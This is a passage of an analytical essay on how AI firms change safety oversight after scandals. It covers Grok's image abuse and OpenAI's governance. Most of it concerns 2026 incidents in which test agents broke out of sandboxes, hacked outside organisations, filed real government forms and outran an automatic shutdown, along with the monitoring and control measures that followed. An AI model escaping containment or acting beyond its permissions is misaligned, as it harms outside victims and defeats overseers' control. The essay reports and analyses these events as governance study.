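A larger scandal followed at the turn of the year, when users of X found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to remove their clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. CNN reported that Musk had objected to restrictions on Grok and that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left.

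xAI's first step, on 9 January 2026, was to limit Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could abuse them without making the images acceptable. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation. On 14 January, the day that Bonta announced an investigation of his own, X said it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the restrictions, it still sometimes produced such images, even when they said that the subject had not agreed.

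Each of xAI's fixes addressed the most recent failure but did little to prevent the next one. After both the July and January scandals, the company announced no body that could overrule Musk. His control is a likely reason, but xAI also differs from OpenAI in selling its chatbot, Grok, as less restricted, so some of the behaviour that caused the scandals was close to what it was offering customers.

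### Who gained the power to stop a release

The quickest changes withdrew something harmful. The only change that gave someone a new power to stop a release took months.

| Change | Time taken | Effect on who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI begins withdrawing the flattering update | 3 days after its release | None |
| OpenAI drops its exit terms | 6 days after the first news report | None |
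| xAI restricts Grok's image editing | About 3 weeks after the abuse began to spread | None |
| OpenAI introduces parental controls | 5 weeks after the Raine lawsuit | None |
| OpenAI makes the safety committee independent | 4 months after the May 2024 departures | Committee can delay releases |
| Attorneys general set their conditions | A year after Delaware's review began | Protects the committee's existing power |

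The committee's history doesn't fit a simple split in which publicity produces gestures and the law produces reform. After a scandal, and before either attorney general had announced a deal, OpenAI's own board gave the committee the power to delay releases. The attorneys general matter more for what happened next. Without them, OpenAI might have ended the nonprofit's oversight, and a committee of the nonprofit would then have had little it could stop.

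In the other cases, legal action and government pressure changed products but gave no one inside the firms a veto. The Raine lawsuit led to new product features, and governments on several continents pressed xAI into restricting its image tools. Jennings and Bonta had leverage that plaintiffs and investigators usually lack, because their opposition could have delayed or blocked a transaction worth billions of dollars that OpenAI wanted to complete, whereas xAI needed no similar permission to keep Grok running.

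Lévesque (2026) argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies, whatever their legal structure, put financial interest first when their missions conflict with the market. OpenAI's restructuring is consistent with that view, since the company accepted the conditions when refusing them would have been expensive. It also suggests that regulators can use financial interest by attaching safety conditions to something a firm needs commercially.

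That leverage shrinks once the deal is done. In November 2026, California had to sue OpenAI to seek changes to its safety practices. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both the company and the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee it. OpenAI's planned public share sale may give the state leverage again. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to any change that would materially weaken its control.

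## What did AI firms change after their agents broke into outside organisations in 2026?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for its most advanced training runs and cut them off from the live internet. Within two months, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed similar break-ins by their own models, which allows a rough comparison of the four responses. Much of the firms' response was temporary or is still unfinished. There is no public sign that any of them gave anyone outside its management a new power to stop a training run.

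### Who found the break-ins

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The break-ins all happened while the firms or their contractors were testing agents, not while customers were using them.

Hugging Face noticed an intruder in its systems in mid-July. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 July, Anthropic said its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three unnamed organisations. The tests went back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 5 August, Meta said its Muse model had hacked a company after Irregular, a security startup, misconfigured a test. On 18 September, Google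 disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the news about Hugging Face prompted the other admissions. That is plausible, since Anthropic's admission came nine days after OpenAI's. The Claude and Gemini break-ins happened in the spring but became crises only in the summer, when OpenAI's public embarrassment gave the other firms a reason to search their own records or explain themselves.

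More cases came out in the autumn. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but used the real one when the copy failed to load. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

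Other incidents went unnoticed or unreported for more than two months. The co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, gives examples in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. A Claude model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. He counts about 30 unauthorised actions that the four firms disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He thinks the true number is probably above 80. California's attorney general alleges 80 at OpenAI alone. These totals use different definitions, but they suggest that the firms' voluntary disclosures are far from complete.

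California officials judged the Hugging Face break-in to be below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

### OpenAI's monitoring and containment

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin reported.

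OpenAI had received a relevant warning. Early in 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, studied the most capable internal models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), published in May, concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. OpenAI may already have been acting on the warning, but the escaped model was still unmonitored in July, and the company made monitoring compulsory only after the break-in.

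The new rule covers all reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful actions) on models at least as capable as one called Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered all use of the newer Astra model with tools. Business Today describes several layers of monitoring. Probes check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, other models check its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the whole record before deciding whether to call a person.

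This is the clearest reform among the four firms' responses. OpenAI wrote the rule down, applied it to a defined class of models, and accepted using about 20% more computing power. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the expense directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI also has a continuing reason to relax the rule, because each run it exempted would use less computing power.

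OpenAI also changed where its models train. Maundrill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that in August the company paused certain work in which models could run code or reach the internet, and added stricter isolation and continuous security testing. By 18 November OpenAI was describing a research system completely cut off from the internet, in which teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find weaknesses.

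The ban on live internet access is also a reform, but OpenAI presents it as the responsible approach given the current state of internet security, monitoring and alignment research (work on getting models to do what their developers intend). This leaves room to loosen the ban later. Loosening it would not necessarily be a mistake, since the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA as evidence of safety built up. But the NIH is a public agency, and OpenAI would be judging its own evidence.

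OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July break-in through its new monitoring system to see whether the system would have caught it. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has verified this result. The test was also easy in one respect, because the people who built the system already knew what the agents had done, and a new incident may look different. The test did not measure how many false alarms staff would have to sort through in an ordinary week.

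A real incident on 20 September is better evidence. During training, a model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to have none. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, an outside company had noticed the intrusion, so detection had improved greatly in two months.

The automatic shutdown failed to stop the model, and the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The replay test could not have revealed this weakness because it measured only how soon an alert would come.

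IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Some news coverage linked the pause to other incidents, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* says the company's incident report links it to the 20 September incident. OpenAI has also built what it calls a control room. The company says this can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each experiment's own shutdown mechanism.

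The control room addresses the specific failure that came before it, much as the 1938 drug law addressed the poisonous medicine that preceded it. Its protection depends on who has the authority to stop a run, and on whether they would use it when the company badly wants the run to finish.

The pauses are good evidence that leaders saw a crisis, because delays hurt a company that is racing its competitors, but they are not reforms. OpenAI gave up about two weeks of one kind of training in August, put its largest planned run on hold and lost another 11 days in September.

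### The rules OpenAI has not finished writing

In August OpenAI promised to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Most of the framework dated from December 2023, and OpenAI said that part no longer suited the systems it was building. The company seems not to have published a rewritten version by the end of November.

OpenAI was still using the old categories eleven weeks after it called its framework out of date. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability, which meant stronger safeguards. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI rated that model Critical too.

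OpenAI's old framework had some force. The company paused work on Astra in August when it thought the model might be Critical. But the promised rewrite can't count as a reform until someone can compare it with the old text, especially the passage that lets OpenAI's leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. If that passage stays the same, the new framework will have improved the advice that reaches the chief executive without making it harder to ignore.

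OpenAI has moved further on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

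By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders. The first review would address a complaint from the Future of Life Institute, which in July was still asking the company to assess models before using them internally.

The weak point is that OpenAI's wording does not require review of its decisions. It wrote that its judgements about safeguards "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The staff who write a safety case will often want the run to continue, so the document is most useful when someone with the authority to stop the run reads it. It is too early to tell whether anyone with that authority does.

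OpenAI's most expensive single decision may have been to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that the company halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and that it said it had to balance the new model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The halt is strong evidence that staff could affect a release at that moment, but weaker evidence of reform, because the public accounts describe a judgement about one model and mention no new rule requiring it. The same executives could decide differently next time if they were under more pressure from a rival.

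OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. The 29 October version says models should work out what people intend instead of following instructions literally. The company admitted that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A document like this changes what staff aim for in training, but nobody knows yet whether it changes how the agents behave.

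### How the four firms compare

Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also reassigned staff. Like OpenAI's pauses, these measures were temporary and chosen by management. They fit the problem, since Claude's break-ins had happened during cyber evaluations. In November Anthropic went further and delayed training its next model, though no single break-in prompted that decision.

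Much less is public about Meta and Google.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the break-in | Hugging Face noticed an intruder, and OpenAI traced it to its agents | Anthropic's staff, in a review of old test runs | Unclear | Unclear |
| Time until disclosure | About a week | Three to four months after the earliest tests | About four months, after a newspaper asked | Unclear |
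| Pauses | Two weeks of some training in August, and 11 days of training and testing in September | Cyber evaluations and riskier training, for several weeks | Little public detail | Little public detail |
| New rules | Compulsory monitoring, and no live internet access in frontier training | New steps promised in November | Little public detail | Little public detail |
| New spending | About 20% extra computing power for monitored work | No public figure | No public figure | No public figure |
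| Outside review since July | METR's investigation of the break-in, and four embedded assessors | METR's review of research speed, with embedded evaluators promised | Little public detail | Little public detail |

OpenAI changed the most, and its break-in was also the most visible, with a named victim that had found the intruder itself. This fits the idea that bigger scandals bring bigger reforms. But OpenAI may also have changed more because Astra was nearing the Critical threshold, and the existing framework would have required tighter controls on that model anyway.

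OpenAI's disclosure within a week is also less impressive than it looks, because Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion and was free to publicise it. In the Australian case, where the victim had not raised the alarm, OpenAI took 84 days to tell it. Anthropic was slow to review the April tests, but its staff found those break-ins by looking for them. In the earlier comparison of police departments, lasting improvement was associated with actively searching for problems rather than waiting for complaints. Anthropic's single review of old records is a start, but it would count for more if the company repeated it on a schedule.

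### Embedded assessors

The firms' most ambitious promise that autumn was to let outside evaluators work inside them. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for evaluators to have "employee-like access" so they could independently judge a company's safety practices, and committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Outside researchers had already seen some of OpenAI's records by then. On 26 August, METR published a brief investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, part of a series of company reviews that it does without payment, according to its *Featured Research*. GovAI considers that investigations of the incident produced concrete lessons, but that they were voluntary and so limited in scope that they left important questions unanswered. Giving investigators employee-like access would have removed much of that limit.

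On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations. Each has its own task:

- Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
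- Transluce is spending six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more material. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's employees use. Since the break-ins happened during internal testing, that last restriction keeps the public from learning about some of the most important systems.

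Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. She said such conversations help assessors find their blind spots. Apollo can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

The commentator thezvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. This may be the most important criticism. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and wanted to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower.

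Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the break-in. He called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. The three have a dispute with the company, but Transluce's account of its terms supports their point about access.

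In its defence, OpenAI cites the lack of agreed standards and says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. It has also agreed with Transluce on a plan for a fuller assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. The details are not final.

Some of the terms are better than the complaints suggest. Transluce takes no payment, controls the text of its report, and will publish which of its requests OpenAI refused. It will also give the Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings, and can raise concerns with the committee directly. That gives the board's part-time directors a way to learn of problems without relying on management.

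Even so, the programme does not yet meet the definition of a reform, because the initial assessments are temporary and OpenAI can decline to renew them. It looks like policy substitution, since OpenAI promised general access but provided four tasks whose limits it negotiated. That judgement will prove too harsh if the broader assessment planned for early 2027 takes place on the terms described. If that assessment is scaled back or cancelled, OpenAI will have received credit for openness after granting only a few months of restricted access.

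### What METR's access to Anthropic produced

METR's review of Anthropic is an example of what outsiders can do with more access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training, computing power and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to prepare safeguards.

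METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was much less certain of this. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that a version of the calculation that includes other firms' models gives only 1.4 times. The measure also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check.

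The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees gave far higher figures in informal polls, saying they were around 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's speed is not the same as the company's.

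For oversight, the more revealing result was the difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR also read, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and added that it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

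The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic's rules use an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers of the public report could not have challenged Anthropic in this way.

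Outsiders still can't check METR's conclusions very well. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company with commercial secrets. An assessor with access to the private text and no stake in the company would be the right person to decide which passages really carry that risk.

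This review should not be counted as a response to the break-ins. McCandlish said that Anthropic had started the process earlier in the year and that it was separate from the embedded evaluators promised in September. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report before anyone knew about the break-ins. In that review, published in May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the company's evidence for this inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and expected the company to revise the public text.

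Anthropic's outside review grew out of an existing practice, while OpenAI announced its embedded programme four months after a scandal. Anthropic's reviewers have already disagreed with the company in public. OpenAI's assessors have yet to publish their first reports, so it is too early to tell whether they can do the same.

### Whether learning by trial and error requires failures

David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework during three and a half years at OpenAI, thinks these rules don't address the underlying problem. After leaving, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" he believed it needed as it hurried from one launch to the next. According to People Matters, his essay criticises "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear.

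A firm that works this way will keep having failures, because it relies on them to learn what to fix. If so, reform after a crisis is OpenAI's usual method applied to larger problems. Robinson argues that this method was tolerable for weaker systems but no longer is. He wants AI firms to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with careful planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to a disaster.

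OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra support this claim, but they do not fully answer the criticism, because the August and September pauses came after agents had already escaped. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the better example because OpenAI acted before the public could use the model.

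The industries Robinson holds up as models also learned by trial and error, which complicates his case. Nuclear utilities founded their inspection institute after Three Mile Island, and aviation's national reporting system followed a fatal crash. These industries differ from AI firms today because they get much of their information from small failures and do not rely on a single safeguard.

The September incident shows how far OpenAI has moved in that direction. The failure was much smaller than July's, the company detected it quickly, and the pause and the control room followed without another incident like the one at Hugging Face. But OpenAI discovered that its automatic shutdown did not work while a model was on the internet. Under Robinson's standard, OpenAI would have needed a second way to stop the run in place before starting it.

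## What have AI firms strengthened without a crisis?

AI firms published their first safety frameworks before any AI system had caused the kind of disaster they feared. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, when the company faced no pressure from an incident or scandal. This refutes the claim that AI firms never reform safety oversight without a prior crisis, unless the public alarm after ChatGPT counts as a crisis. Later cases are less clear, especially Anthropic's decision in autumn 2026 to delay training its next model. The company says no incident caused that decision.

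### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of its kind, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed the models of 2023 at ASL-2. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would be at ASL-3 and need stronger protection against theft and misuse. The company promised to test its models each time their effective computing power grew fourfold, and to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

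The founders' beliefs are the most likely reason Anthropic went first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in July 2023 that all seven had worked at OpenAI and said they left to build a company that put safety first. They were also then ceding control of their board to a team of experts who would have only a limited financial stake in the company's success. This affects who holds power more than a framework does, but it was partly the design of a young company rather than a reform of existing oversight.

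Much of the framework's content came from METR, then called ARC Evals. METR had been working out how a developer could tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, and it published its own outline a week after Anthropic's policy. Specialists therefore had a proposal ready, as in Kingdon's account of reform, and needed only a willing company to adopt it.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after its board dismissed Altman, but it had announced its plan to write such a policy, and the team responsible for it, in October. The British government had also asked leading firms to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November, so firms had reason to expect more scrutiny. The original framework rated models' risk from low to critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model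 only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it rated high or lower.

Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, four days before the next summit opened in Seoul. It defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards, and planned to test often enough to notice when a model was approaching one. It said it might pause release or further development if safeguards weren't ready, which was looser wording than Anthropic's.

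At Seoul, sixteen firms promised to publish frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks within about a week of the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline mattered. About a dozen firms had a framework by the end of 2025, though some Seoul signatories did not.

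Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen Chinese firms made a separate promise in December 2024 to assess models for safety before release. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework for other developers to copy. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risks that can lead to limits on further development or release.

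Competition for staff may also have helped the practice spread. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes a passage in which Amodei recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. After a few recruits had done so, he writes, those companies usually became much more interested in those practices. This is his own account, and he gives no figures.

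Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended firms' decision to adopt frameworks before they understood the risks better, because mature research could take decades. He compared the frameworks to a minimum viable product, an early version that a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he accepted that such rules would often be vague and poorly justified. He suggested judging firms by how often they revised their frameworks and whether they eventually resolved the open questions.

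Publishing early also demanded little of firms, because no model had yet reached a threshold that required the most expensive safeguards, and firms could rewrite the rules before that happened, as some later did. The frameworks show that firms will write rules without a crisis, but they are much weaker evidence that firms will accept burdensome limits without one.

### Whether the alarm after ChatGPT was a crisis

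ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The following March, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In May, the leaders of OpenAI called for international governance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023) notes that OpenAI's official blog had not used the word between 2015 and 2022, and asks whether a few months of progress justified the change.

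Altman's concern long predated the alarm of 2023. The Algorithmic Bridge traces it to a two-part essay he wrote in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, arguing that people should fear superintelligence and regulate it. The 2023 alarm gave him an audience and governments a reason to hold the summits that later produced deadlines.

I don't think this alarm was a crisis. People were reacting mainly to what AI might do later, and no single harm or exposure of misconduct forced firms to respond. Counting any period of widespread worry as a crisis would make the claim that firms reform only after crises untestable. The evidence better fits the claim that most firms need some outside pressure, which a summit deadline can provide without anyone being harmed. Anthropic's framework is the hardest to explain this way, because its founders had put safety at the centre of their company before ChatGPT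 existed.

### When a test result triggers stronger safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic had to apply the stricter safeguards in its framework for the first time, which placed some burden on the company. Its tests suggested that a new model, Claude Opus 4, might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but it could not rule this out. The safeguards included filters to block dangerous answers about biological weapons and limits on how quickly data could leave the systems that held the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

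In 2023, Anthropic's leaders wrote a rule based on a prediction. A measurement led them to follow it in 2025, though nobody had been harmed. Following an existing rule isn't a new reform, but it is good evidence that the rule had some effect.

Like a crisis, a threshold can give a firm a specific problem to fix by a particular date. But it is a weaker constraint when the firm chooses the tests, interprets the results and can change the rule. Obsolete criticized the 2025 release over such a change. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would give warning of ASL-4, but it later dropped part of that promise.

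Anthropic also strengthened its organisation between these events. In October 2024 it said it would set up an executive risk council and an in-house security team, and sweep its offices for hidden listening devices. By the following spring it had built both groups, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. It also specified new thresholds that would trigger stronger security, including a model's ability to help a state programme with moderate resources develop chemical or biological weapons, or to do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. No known crisis prompted these changes, and they got little attention.

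An example with a larger commercial sacrifice came in 2026. Anthropic called its Mythos model too dangerous for the public, and Amodei, its chief executive, later said that the company had held it back from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, he estimated that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. The decision concerned a single model and came before the Hugging Face break-in. It shows that Anthropic would give up some commercial advantage without a public crisis, though the estimate of how much it lost is Amodei's own.

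### Anthropic's essays and its training delay

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that AI companies slow down enough for safety work to catch up. Companies would first admit permanent outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Finally, governments would seek a wider agreement that included China.

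The Anthropic co-founder's position had hardened because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

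On 30 November Amodei published a second part, which announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. He wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if progress on safety was not good enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He argued that six weeks is substantial because leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart.

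Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, along with the delay, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical team leaders, to safety projects. It had also built tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but they may use it for safety and security work once the company has cleared it for internal use. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without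 human guidance.

The wait will slow research by much less than 14 days, because staff can keep using the older model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new model made research 20% faster. Work that took 14 days with the old model would then take about 11.7 days, so the wait would delay research by a little over two days. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, which would delay research by 10 to 15 days on the same assumption.

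His other proposals for legislation would give outsiders much more power. Firms would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and regulators could block training as well as release. The law would require firms to give evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic had voluntarily promised this access in September, but thezvi wrote that the firms were not fully providing it, partly because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

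The delay is temporary, so it isn't a reform. The higher standard behind it could be a reform if Anthropic wrote the standard down and applied it to later models. The 14-day wait is closer to a reform because it covers a class of models, but Amodei called it an experiment.

### Whether the delay was proactive

Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred had caused the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying "we undertook it proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". His statement leaves open whether the summer's events contributed indirectly, by changing what he considered an adequate standard.

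Some of the record supports Anthropic's account. Amodei was already worried about the speed of AI before the Hugging Face break-in. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to a wise tree that takes a day to say hello. Anthropic had also held back Mythos by then. One of the delay's stated aims was to protect weights from thieves, which is a different problem from the summer's break-ins by the firms' own agents.

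Anthropic had disclosed the delay before the essay, in its stock-market filing of 26 October. The company said it had postponed pretraining for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It listed the postponement among the risks to investors, warning that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because false statements in such a filing carry legal risk.

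Other evidence suggests the crisis had a delayed effect. Amodei had named the Hugging Face attack in September as a reason for slowing down. Anthropic had paused some training and moved staff to safety work in August after finding break-ins by its own models, and the November changes continued in that direction. The filing that disclosed the delay also described models escaping from their tests. In November, Amodei gave better alignment as an aim, which addresses those failures more directly than protection against theft does.

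Anthropic's position had also changed since June. Tech Trenches describes an earlier pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, but by autumn Anthropic was delaying on its own. The summer's incidents could explain the change. So could OpenAI's pauses, which a commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested had made a few weeks' delay less of a disadvantage for rivals. He added that Chinese developers seemed to be falling behind. If he is right, weaker competition influenced Anthropic's decision as much as foresight or fear did.

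Investors are another possible audience. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, and Amodei published the essay eleven days later. The shares rose 15.9% that day, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them then because the stock was joining a set of global indexes. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how investors saw the delay. The offering may explain why Amodei publicised the decision when he did, but it is a poor explanation for the decision itself, which the company had first presented to investors as a risk.

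I think the crisis probably contributed to the delay, even if no particular incident triggered it. Amodei's own September essay is the best evidence for this. But the public record can't show whether Anthropic would have delayed anyway, or even that it was ready to start in November. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Internal records could settle much of this:

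- Training schedules from before July would show whether Anthropic had really planned to start in November and whether the necessary computers were available.
- Drafts of the new security and alignment standard would show whether work on it began before the break-ins, and which failures later versions added.
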